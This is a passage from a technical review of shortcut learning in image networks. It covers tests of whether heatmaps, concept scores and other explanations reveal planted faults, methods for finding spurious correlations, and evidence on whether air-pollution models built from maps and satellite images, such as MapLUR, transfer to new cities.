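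The explanations were heatmaps (from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
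| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But the group shown influential training images also gave the sound model a median rating of 3, so it was no warier of the faulty model than of the sound one.

When participants were warned, only the TCAV group rated the faulty model clearly negatively. TCAV lists the suspect signal by name alongside the legitimate concepts, whereas users have to spot it themselves in a heatmap. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might do better. But people auditing a real model would rarely get such a specific warning.

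### Information that people cannot see

In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the three measures are hard to interpret and that their units differ between heatmaps, concepts and training images. They illustrate this with a fake method that outputs heatmaps of pure noise. On a toy task with simple shapes, it scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, while a method designed to be perfect scored 1.000, so a user of the 2022 scale would have rated the noise as an excellent explanation.

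They propose replacing the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced them, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the explanations contained no usable information about the fault.

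The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. The classifier identified faulty networks from their heatmaps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and 72% to 83% on simpler flat shapes. With influential training images instead of heatmaps, its accuracy was 68% to 89%, and with extracted concepts it was 57% to 74%.

The classifier succeeded even with images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class the signal had never appeared in. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heatmaps of such images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that revealed the fault. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network processes other classes too.

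The two papers are compatible. The first found that people do not notice an unsuspected signal, and the second found that the explanations still contain traces of it. But the classifier is not yet a tool for finding unknown shortcuts. It was trained on 70 networks planted with the same signal it later had to detect, so someone had to know the signal beforehand. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, and then check whether it recognises networks that rely on noise.

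### Searching for a shortcut without a list

Several methods try to find shortcuts nobody has suspected, rather than test for suspected ones. An older one, SpRAy, computes heatmaps for many images and sorts them into clusters, so that a person can look at a few typical patterns. In one of its successes, researchers used it to discover that an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular dataset had this tag.

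Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy with little data and very few images in which the shortcut and the label disagreed. It performed poorly with complex features and with this imbalance. A rare pattern may have too few heatmaps to form its own cluster.

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, break the network's internal numbers for image patches into about ten unnamed concepts per class. For each misclassified image, they calculate how the internal numbers would have to change to make the right answer more likely, and note which concepts appear or disappear. Suppose a network has learned that waterbirds come with water. When it misses a waterbird standing in a forest, the correction should add "water". When it mistakes a landbird on a lake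 for a waterbird, the correction should remove "water". The suspicion score is

score = ½ × (net share of missed cases where the correction adds the concept + net share of false alarms where it removes the concept).

If the correction adds "water" in 70% of the missed cases and removes it in 60% of the false alarms, the score is 0.65. In the team's tests on a bird dataset, concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, although the method had been given no information that backgrounds mattered. Suppressing these concepts raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts resulted in about 44%.

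The results on photographs of faces were less clear. The planted shortcut was gender, but the suspicious concepts mostly showed the shape and length of hair and correlated only weakly with the gender label. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method based on patches cannot capture it as one concept. The method also needs the model to make enough mistakes, and a shortcut that never fails in the available data causes none there. In the bird dataset, 5% of the training images broke the link between bird and background.

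*LADDER* (2024) also starts from misclassified images, but uses a language model to suggest what they have in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. It recovered the known problem groups in its test datasets and found some failures that nobody had recorded. It cannot analyse a network without a concept layer.

Describing image features in words can make a shortcut easy to recognise. *S²COPE* (2026) used a vision-language model to generate concepts for 29,967 images of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear alongside harmless lesions. The model had no list of artefacts, but it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker", which a dermatologist would immediately recognise as unrelated to cancer. People still had to decide which concepts to remove, and the team used labels for the patches at that stage.

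Finding the patches did not solve the problem. Inserting a patch initially made the system miss 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously recognised, and it still missed 59.9% after the team filtered the data and retrained the final classifier.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that are strongly connected to a class inside the network but rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. In a widely used image classifier, this method picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Instead of a list of suspected shortcuts, it needs statistics on which things normally occur together, drawn from data without the same bias.

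### Signals with no visible shape

None of these methods is well suited to revealing a shortcut such as blur. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for such signals. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. They look for a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

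Trying every combination would take too long, so the search narrows over six stages. Each stage samples 60% of what remained after the previous one, leaving about 5% of the patterns (0.6⁶) at the end. The team keeps the combinations with which the network makes the smallest errors. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, the search takes about 220 hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for an earlier method.

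Wang and colleagues found that both convolutional networks and newer designs could recognise some classes from these small sets, which mostly correspond to texture. The sets helped recognition when new test images had similar textures but hurt it when the images were drawings or cartoons. A small set that is enough to recognise a class may therefore be a shortcut, but a person still has to decide whether the texture is a legitimate part of the class, as the texture of a forest seen from above may well be.

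### An audit that starts with a suspect

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), describes an audit method that needs a known attribute to start from, such as a patient's sex, although the title suggests a search for unknown shortcuts. The team trains two extra networks on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced, one to predict the label and the other to predict the attribute. Regions where the audited network's heatmap resembles the attribute network's, in ways that the label network's heatmap cannot explain, count as evidence of a shortcut.

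The new step is to group images by where this evidence appears, because one average heatmap can hide several different patterns. In chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex, the evidence concentrated around the breast shadow and areas below the lungs. The groups also helped to find errors. The team used them to select the riskiest 20% of new images, which contained well over 20% of the errors.

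Achara and colleagues state that they work with known attributes, unlike methods that look for unknown groups of errors. Their audit can therefore show where and how a suspected shortcut appears, including in forms nobody expected, but someone has to name the attribute first. For MapLUR, that attribute could be the London borough or the date when volunteers last edited the map.

### What carries over to maps and satellite images

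The studies that planted signals used X-rays, dogs and simple shapes. The audit by Achara and colleagues covered faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions, and Vitry and colleagues used digits, birds and faces. None of these studies used street maps or satellite images, so we can only infer how well their methods would find a shortcut in one.

The same logical gap exists for satellite images, since it does not depend on the type of image. The blur result is probably the most worrying for them, because haze, season, camera and sharpening also affect an entire image and have no outline. If a supplier photographed cities with a sharper camera than the countryside, sharpness alone would predict pollution or income fairly well. Land-use maps have no category for sharpness, and the X-ray results suggest that a heatmap would not show it either.

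Street maps contain fewer possible shortcuts because software draws every tile in the same style. MapLUR's OpenStreetMap tiles also had no street names. A model could still use other shortcuts, such as how thoroughly volunteers have mapped an area. A district where someone has drawn every building and footpath looks different from one with only streets, and mapping effort may vary with wealth or popularity as well as traffic.

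Researchers working with satellite data have begun to look beyond lists of known features. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied two sets of satellite embeddings, which describe every 10-metre pixel on land with 64 or 128 numbers. They split the embeddings into 1,024 features, about 16 of which are active at a time, and compared these features with reference maps of roads, land cover and other properties, sorted into 20 groups. For one set of embeddings, 88% of the features matched at most one group, and most matched none.

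An unsuspected cue might turn up among those unmatched features, much as image faults in Greenland did in the work of Betti and colleagues. But a version with a random, untrained dictionary of features also matched few groups. A feature that matches nothing may therefore be a side effect of the method, and Benson and colleagues attribute the low number of matches to sparsity. They also tried using the features to detect places unlike the training data and judged the results not yet reliable enough for practical use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that such decompositions in general show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training set.

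A planted-signal test would be easy to run on MapLUR. The team could draw a small symbol on every training tile with more than 60 µg/m³ of NO₂, retrain the network, and confirm that adding the symbol to other tiles raises the estimate. They would then give air pollution experts who knew nothing about the symbol the heatmaps, road test results and surrogate regression for this network and for one trained on unmarked tiles. If the experts could not tell which network was faulty, the original checks would offer little protection against a cue nobody had thought to check for. At 50 minutes per training run, training 200 networks, as Cardozo and colleagues did for each signal, would take only about a week.

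Methods that look for shortcuts in a model's mistakes would need more adaptation. MapLUR estimates a quantity, so "misclassified" would have to become something like "wrong by more than 10 µg/m³". Finding suitable mistakes would be harder, because MapLUR's test tiles share the quirks of its training data. The search would need NO₂ readings from a place where the shortcut cue and pollution are no longer correlated.

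## Whether a match with known features predicts success in a new place

Premise 5 is that a network that uses the intended signal will also work elsewhere. Steininger and colleagues could not test this for MapLUR because they had no similar dataset for another city, so evidence on premise 5 has to come from other models. They say that researchers need to evaluate the network in every new area before relying on it, and will usually have to fit it to some local data. MapLUR's results are also limited because its NO₂ values were simulated.

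### Labels that already contain the roads

MapLUR was trained on London NO₂ values simulated by a dispersion model. The dispersion model's inputs include road and rail networks, traffic, aviation, industrial premises, fuel use in homes and businesses, and fires. Roads raise the simulated NO₂ because the modellers assigned traffic to them. When MapLUR's estimate rises after a trunk road is added, the network has therefore learned part of how the dispersion model calculates NO₂, which is a weaker result than finding out what drives measured pollution.

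Suppose simulated NO₂ follows 30 + 20 × traffic, while real NO₂ follows 30 + 12 × traffic + 8 × boilers, with each feature either 0 or 1. A network trained on the simulated values learns that traffic adds 20. It passes the check against roads and gets a perfect score on the test points, because their labels come from the same formula. But its estimate is 8 µg/m³ too high on a busy street without boilers and 8 µg/m³ too low on a quiet street with them.

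The gap between labels and readings can be large. Sorek-Hamer, von Pohle and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Meter-Scale Air Quality Estimation in Urban Environments*, trained a network on satellite images of London, Vancouver and Los Angeles, using maps from land-use regression as labels. On unseen images from the three cities, the network's RMSE for NO₂ was 4.9 µg/m³ against the labels. Its RMSE was 16.7 µg/m³ against readings from 31 monitoring stations, only two of which were in New York, an additional test city. The labels correlated with station readings at 0.78 in Vancouver but only 0.1 in London, although London had just seven NO₂ stations.

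MapLUR's result still shows that a network can learn the link between main roads and high NO₂ from coloured pixels and a list of numbers, without anyone telling it what a road is. If the dispersion model is right about traffic, a network that copies it is right too, but evidence that either is right has to come from measurements.

### The same road in two cities

A network can measure road length perfectly in two cities and still predict pollution wrongly in one of them, because the relation between roads and pollution can differ. In an invented example, NO₂ in the first city is 20 + 0.20 × R, where R is the length of main road in a tile, in metres. The second city has cleaner vehicles and less background pollution, so NO₂ there is 15 + 0.10 × R. The network learned the first city's equation, so it overestimates NO₂ in the second.

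| Main road in the tile (m) | Network's estimate (µg/m³) | True value in the second city (µg/m³) | Error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 40 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 80 | 36 | 23 | 13 |

The squared errors add up to 275, and the true values' squared distances from their mean add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 275/32 = −7.6. Checking what the network uses would not reveal the problem, as with the High Street that lost its traffic.

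The network does rank the three streets correctly, which may be enough for someone choosing where to put a sampler. Two local readings, one on the first street and one on the third, would be enough to correct the equation, but they would not help with a pollution source missing from the map. *Beyond here and now*, which estimates pollution from street photographs, lists several such sources that matter in low- and middle-income countries, including wood and other biomass burned for cooking, diesel generators run during power cuts, and Saharan dust.

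Buildings also change how a road affects air quality. Hong Kong has more than 10,000 buildings over 40 metres tall, and its narrow streets form deep canyons. Wei, Hao and colleagues measured nitrogen oxides there with sensors on buses (*Combining Google Traffic Map with Deep Learning Model*). Adding live congestion data to their named features improved the model by 9% to 17%. An ordinary street map doesn't show congestion or building heights.

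The scale of the map can also differ between places. Online maps use a projection in which, at the same zoom level, a pixel covers more ground near the equator. Steininger and colleagues' 80-metre tiles were 106 pixels wide in London before resizing, but would be only about 67 pixels wide in Lagos. OpenStreetMap's style sets the width of a road's line in pixels, so a 16-pixel line would fill 15% of the tile's width in London and 24% in Lagos. MapLUR's estimates tend to rise with road width, so it would probably give the Lagos street a higher value for no physical reason. Redrawing the Lagos tiles at London's scale would fix this.

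### Image models trained on measurements

The Flemish network that Weichenthal and colleagues trained on aerial photographs avoids the circularity because its labels came from measured NO₂. Volunteers collected the roughly 20,000 labels over four weeks in May 2018, and the organisers scaled the readings to annual means. The network had an R² of 0.79 and an RMSE of 3.58 µg/m³. If its heatmaps are right about streets and green areas, they provide some information about real NO₂.

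These results are weak evidence about performance in a new place, because the team did not hold out a whole city. It divided the sites into 11 equal parts, used one to choose the settings, and trained and tested on the other ten in rotation. Flanders covers about 13,600 km², or 0.68 km² per site, while the wider of the two photographs covers 0.94 km². Many test photographs must therefore show some of the same ground as training photographs.

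Lloyd, Ganji and colleagues (2023) also used measurements in *Predicting spatial variations in annual average outdoor ultrafine particle concentrations*. They drove instruments around Montreal and Toronto for a year and kept results for 12,870 stretches of road, each 100 metres long. Ultrafine particles are less than 0.1 micrometres across. For each city, they built a land-use regression, a neural network that used only aerial images, and a model combining the two.

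| Ultrafine particles, R² | Land-use regression | Images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Toronto | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The team held out blocks of about 1.2 by 0.6 km, which is a stricter test than holding out single points at random, but again did not hold out a whole city. The regression's inputs included latitude and longitude, which would be useless anywhere else.

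Lloyd and colleagues also trained models on both cities together, and these did worse than the single-city models. If images were related to particles in the same way in Montreal and Toronto, twice as much data should have helped, or at least done no harm. Both are large Canadian cities with similar climates, so this is a discouraging sign for transfer to less similar places.

The image network for Toronto predicted very high concentrations more often than the regression did, while in Montreal the regression did so more often. The difference was much smaller in the models trained on both cities. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that the Toronto network may have learned features specific to Toronto.

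The team's image networks mostly passed checks against known features. Pasting a major highway into a picture of a residential area in Montreal raised the estimate from 7,935 to 25,259 particles per cubic centimetre. But pasting a forest into a residential image raised the estimate for black carbon, a sooty pollutant, by 99 nanograms per cubic metre, when it should have lowered it. The team thinks such edits are probably inadequate for testing what the networks have learned.

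### Tests in a city the network had never seen

Sorek-Hamer and colleagues held out a whole city, New York. The table gives the RMSE against the land-use regression maps. The figures in brackets are the RMSE divided by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a city's values. PM₂.₅ is the mass of airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across.

| City | NO₂ (µg/m³) | PM₂.₅ (µg/m³) |
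|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.6 (0.48) | 1.5 (0.74) |
| Vancouver | 4.2 (0.99) | 2.0 (0.59) |
| London | 6.6 (0.55) | 1.7 (1.19) |
| New York, not used in training | 20.2 (1.78) | 1.9 (1.50) |

For NO₂, the error in New York was about four times the error in the training cities combined. For PM₂.₅, the error of 1.9 µg/m³ was too large to tell most New York neighbourhoods apart, because the middle half of the city's values lie within about 1.3 µg/m³ of one another.

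Scores pooled over several cities can also overstate how well a model predicts. The networks explained 87% of the variation in PM₂.₅ and 91% of that in NO₂ across the three training cities. Average NO₂ was 41 µg/m³ in London but 8 µg/m³ in Vancouver. By a rough calculation from the cities' averages, a model that only recognised the city and predicted its average would explain more than half of the variation in each pollutant.

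The team says the networks learned the effects of green areas and roads. When it pasted greenery, roads and housing into satellite images, the PM₂.₅ estimates changed as expected. But the networks clearly underestimated pollution in Central Park. Each network receives an image of a patch only 100 or 200 metres wide, in which a park in the middle of Manhattan looks almost the same as a green area outside the city. The networks had identified the right feature and its usual effect, but their estimates were still wrong because this park is surrounded by Manhattan.

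Something similar happened within the training data, where the NO₂ network underestimated concentrations on roads around central London by up to 15 µg/m³. Sorek-Hamer and colleagues suggest that the cause may be London's heavier congestion and its larger share of diesel vehicles, which satellite images do not show.

Street photographs show more of the traffic, but networks trained on them can still fail in a new city. In *What you see is what you breathe?*, Suel, Sorek-Hamer and colleagues (2022) collected about 820,000 street photographs from London, New York and Vancouver, with labels from a dispersion model for London and from land-use regression for the other two. Within a city, the networks reached an R² of 0.52 to 0.75 for NO₂. When the team tested on each city after training on the other two, R² ranged from zero to 0.67. When they applied networks from these cities to Accra and Hong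 Kong, where they had real measurements, R² was between zero and 0.21.

In the most polluted places, heatmaps for the networks trained within one city highlighted roads, cars and dense buildings, all features an expert would have approved of. These heatmaps come from different networks than the ones in the transfer tests, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives little reason to think that sensible heatmaps predict success elsewhere.

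### Adapting a network without local readings

Yadav, Sorek-Hamer and colleagues (2023), in *Using deep transfer learning and satellite imagery to estimate urban air quality*, tried to improve transfer between cities. An ordinary network trained on Los Angeles had an R² of 0.81 there and 0.24 in New York. The team then trained a version that also received images of New York, but no pollution values from it. They trained a second network, the critic, to identify an image's city from the first network's internal numbers, and trained the first network to prevent this, which pushes it towards features that look the same in both cities.

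| New city | Ordinary network, R² | Adapted network, R² |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.243 | 0.642 |
| Accra | 0.276 | 0.541 |

For Accra, the team trained the model on both Los Angeles and New York. The New York result again compares the model with land-use regression. The Accra result uses measurements, but from only ten sites. If 0.541 is treated as a squared correlation, the usual 95% interval for ten points is about 0.04 to 0.87.

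The method can correct for differences in how cities look, but not for the same road causing less pollution in a new city. In the invented example with two cities, the errors of 5 to 13 µg/m³ would remain even if the images matched perfectly. Yadav and colleagues likewise expect the shared features to be less useful when the sources of pollution differ greatly between the two places. Their network also predicted values above 100 µg/m³ in New York poorly, because values in Los Angeles rarely exceeded 65 µg/m³.

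One result favours known features. Both networks received the distance from each patch to the nearest major road, taken from OpenStreetMap, as an extra input. Without this input, the ordinary network lost all its predictive power in New York, while the adapted one still predicted the general pattern. The ordinary network therefore relied mostly on a hand-crafted feature to predict in New York, and whatever it had learned about roads from the Los Angeles images was not enough to replace that feature.

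### Models that use only known features

Land-use regression offers a simpler test of premise 5. Its inputs are almost entirely roads and land use, so we don't need a heatmap to check that it uses them. Suel and colleagues report that these models perform poorly in other cities without local calibration, and cite earlier work with R² values between 0.33 and 0.51. This suggests that relying on recognised features is not enough for a model to transfer well.

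Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperlocal Air Pollution Mapping*, applied land-use regressions from Copenhagen and Rotterdam to Amsterdam. They adjusted for differences in the cities' features but used no Amsterdam readings to build the model. Its R² in Amsterdam was 0.35, about the same as that of a regression built from 20 days of driving around the city with instruments. All three are fairly flat northern European cities with presumably similar vehicles, so this was an easy test of transfer.

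Some of what a model learns from known features in one country also applies in another. In an experiment with OpenLUR that Steininger describes, models estimated London's simulated NO₂ from named OpenStreetMap features. With only 20 points in London, adding 180 from Zurich raised R² by 0.29 for one type of model and 0.21 for another. This is impressive because the Zurich data were measurements of a different pollutant, ultrafine particles. The benefit shrank quickly with 40 to 60 London points, and beyond that the Zurich data no longer seemed to help.

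In both cases, knowledge from elsewhere helped about as much as a small local measurement campaign. That is useful in a city with no instruments, but it is much less than premise 5 implies, even though these models meet the premise's condition about as well as any model could.

### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

*Cross-Resolution Attention Network for High-Resolution PM2.5 Prediction* (2026) tests transfer between continents by applying a model trained on Europe, unchanged, to North America and India. The model uses weather and air-quality data instead of street maps. North America has sources and concentrations similar to Europe's, so most of its values lay within the training range. On the Indo-Gangetic Plain, however, PM₂.₅ reaches 80 µg/m³, against about 20 in the European data. The paper concludes that "transferability is bounded by the emission regime", meaning the mix and strength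 of local sources. According to the paper, three to six months of local data should close the gap.

*Transport Network, Graph, and Air Pollution* (2025) is closer to MapLUR. It links OpenStreetMap road networks to annual PM₂.₅ and NO₂ in about 1,690 cities, then applies the trained model to maps of 110 cities. The training pictures showed pollution as colours along the roads. Greyscale copies might have kept traces of that information, so the test used pure black-and-white maps.

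Geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of satellite data, are the newest candidates for a global method. Researchers reuse their embeddings for many tasks. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations describes each 10-metre square of land with an embedding of 64 numbers. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that estimated NO₂ and three other pollutants from these numbers alone, and *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place* (2026) cites a case study of air quality in Quito.

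*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AlphaEarth and two other foundation models predicted 14 measures of crime, income, health and travel in six US metropolitan areas. The measures did not include pollution. With AlphaEarth, the average R² for travel was about 0.53 in Seattle but only 0.15 in Houston.

Gong and colleagues write that the embeddings transfer across different cities, but they split neighbourhoods at random, so every model had training data from the cities it was tested on. The 0.15 is the score of a model trained on Houston data. The results show that the same 64 numbers can be useful in many cities once someone has local data, but not that a relation learned in Seattle holds in Houston. For air pollution, there seems to be no published test of whether a model built on such embeddings in one city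 works in another.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these studies tests whether models that agree better with known features also predict better in new places. There may be no such study for pollution models, although most of what one would need already exists.

A researcher could train 40 networks of different designs on one city and record how well roads and land use account for each network's output, and how the output changes when a road is added. The researcher would then score every network against measurements in other cities. The study should compare networks that are equally accurate in the training city, since a generally better network might do well on every test. It would also need many cities, because testing the networks only in Accra would provide a lot of information about the networks but little about how often a relation learned in one city fails in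 another.

Yadav and colleagues already have a small version of this test. Their ordinary and adapted networks learned from the same pollution values in Los Angeles, but the ordinary network scored 0.243 in New York and the adapted one scored 0.642. They attribute the adapted network's success to features such as freeways and green areas, which stand out in its Grad-CAM heatmaps, but they show no heatmaps for the ordinary network. If the same features stand out there too, nobody could have used the heatmaps to predict which network would work in New York.
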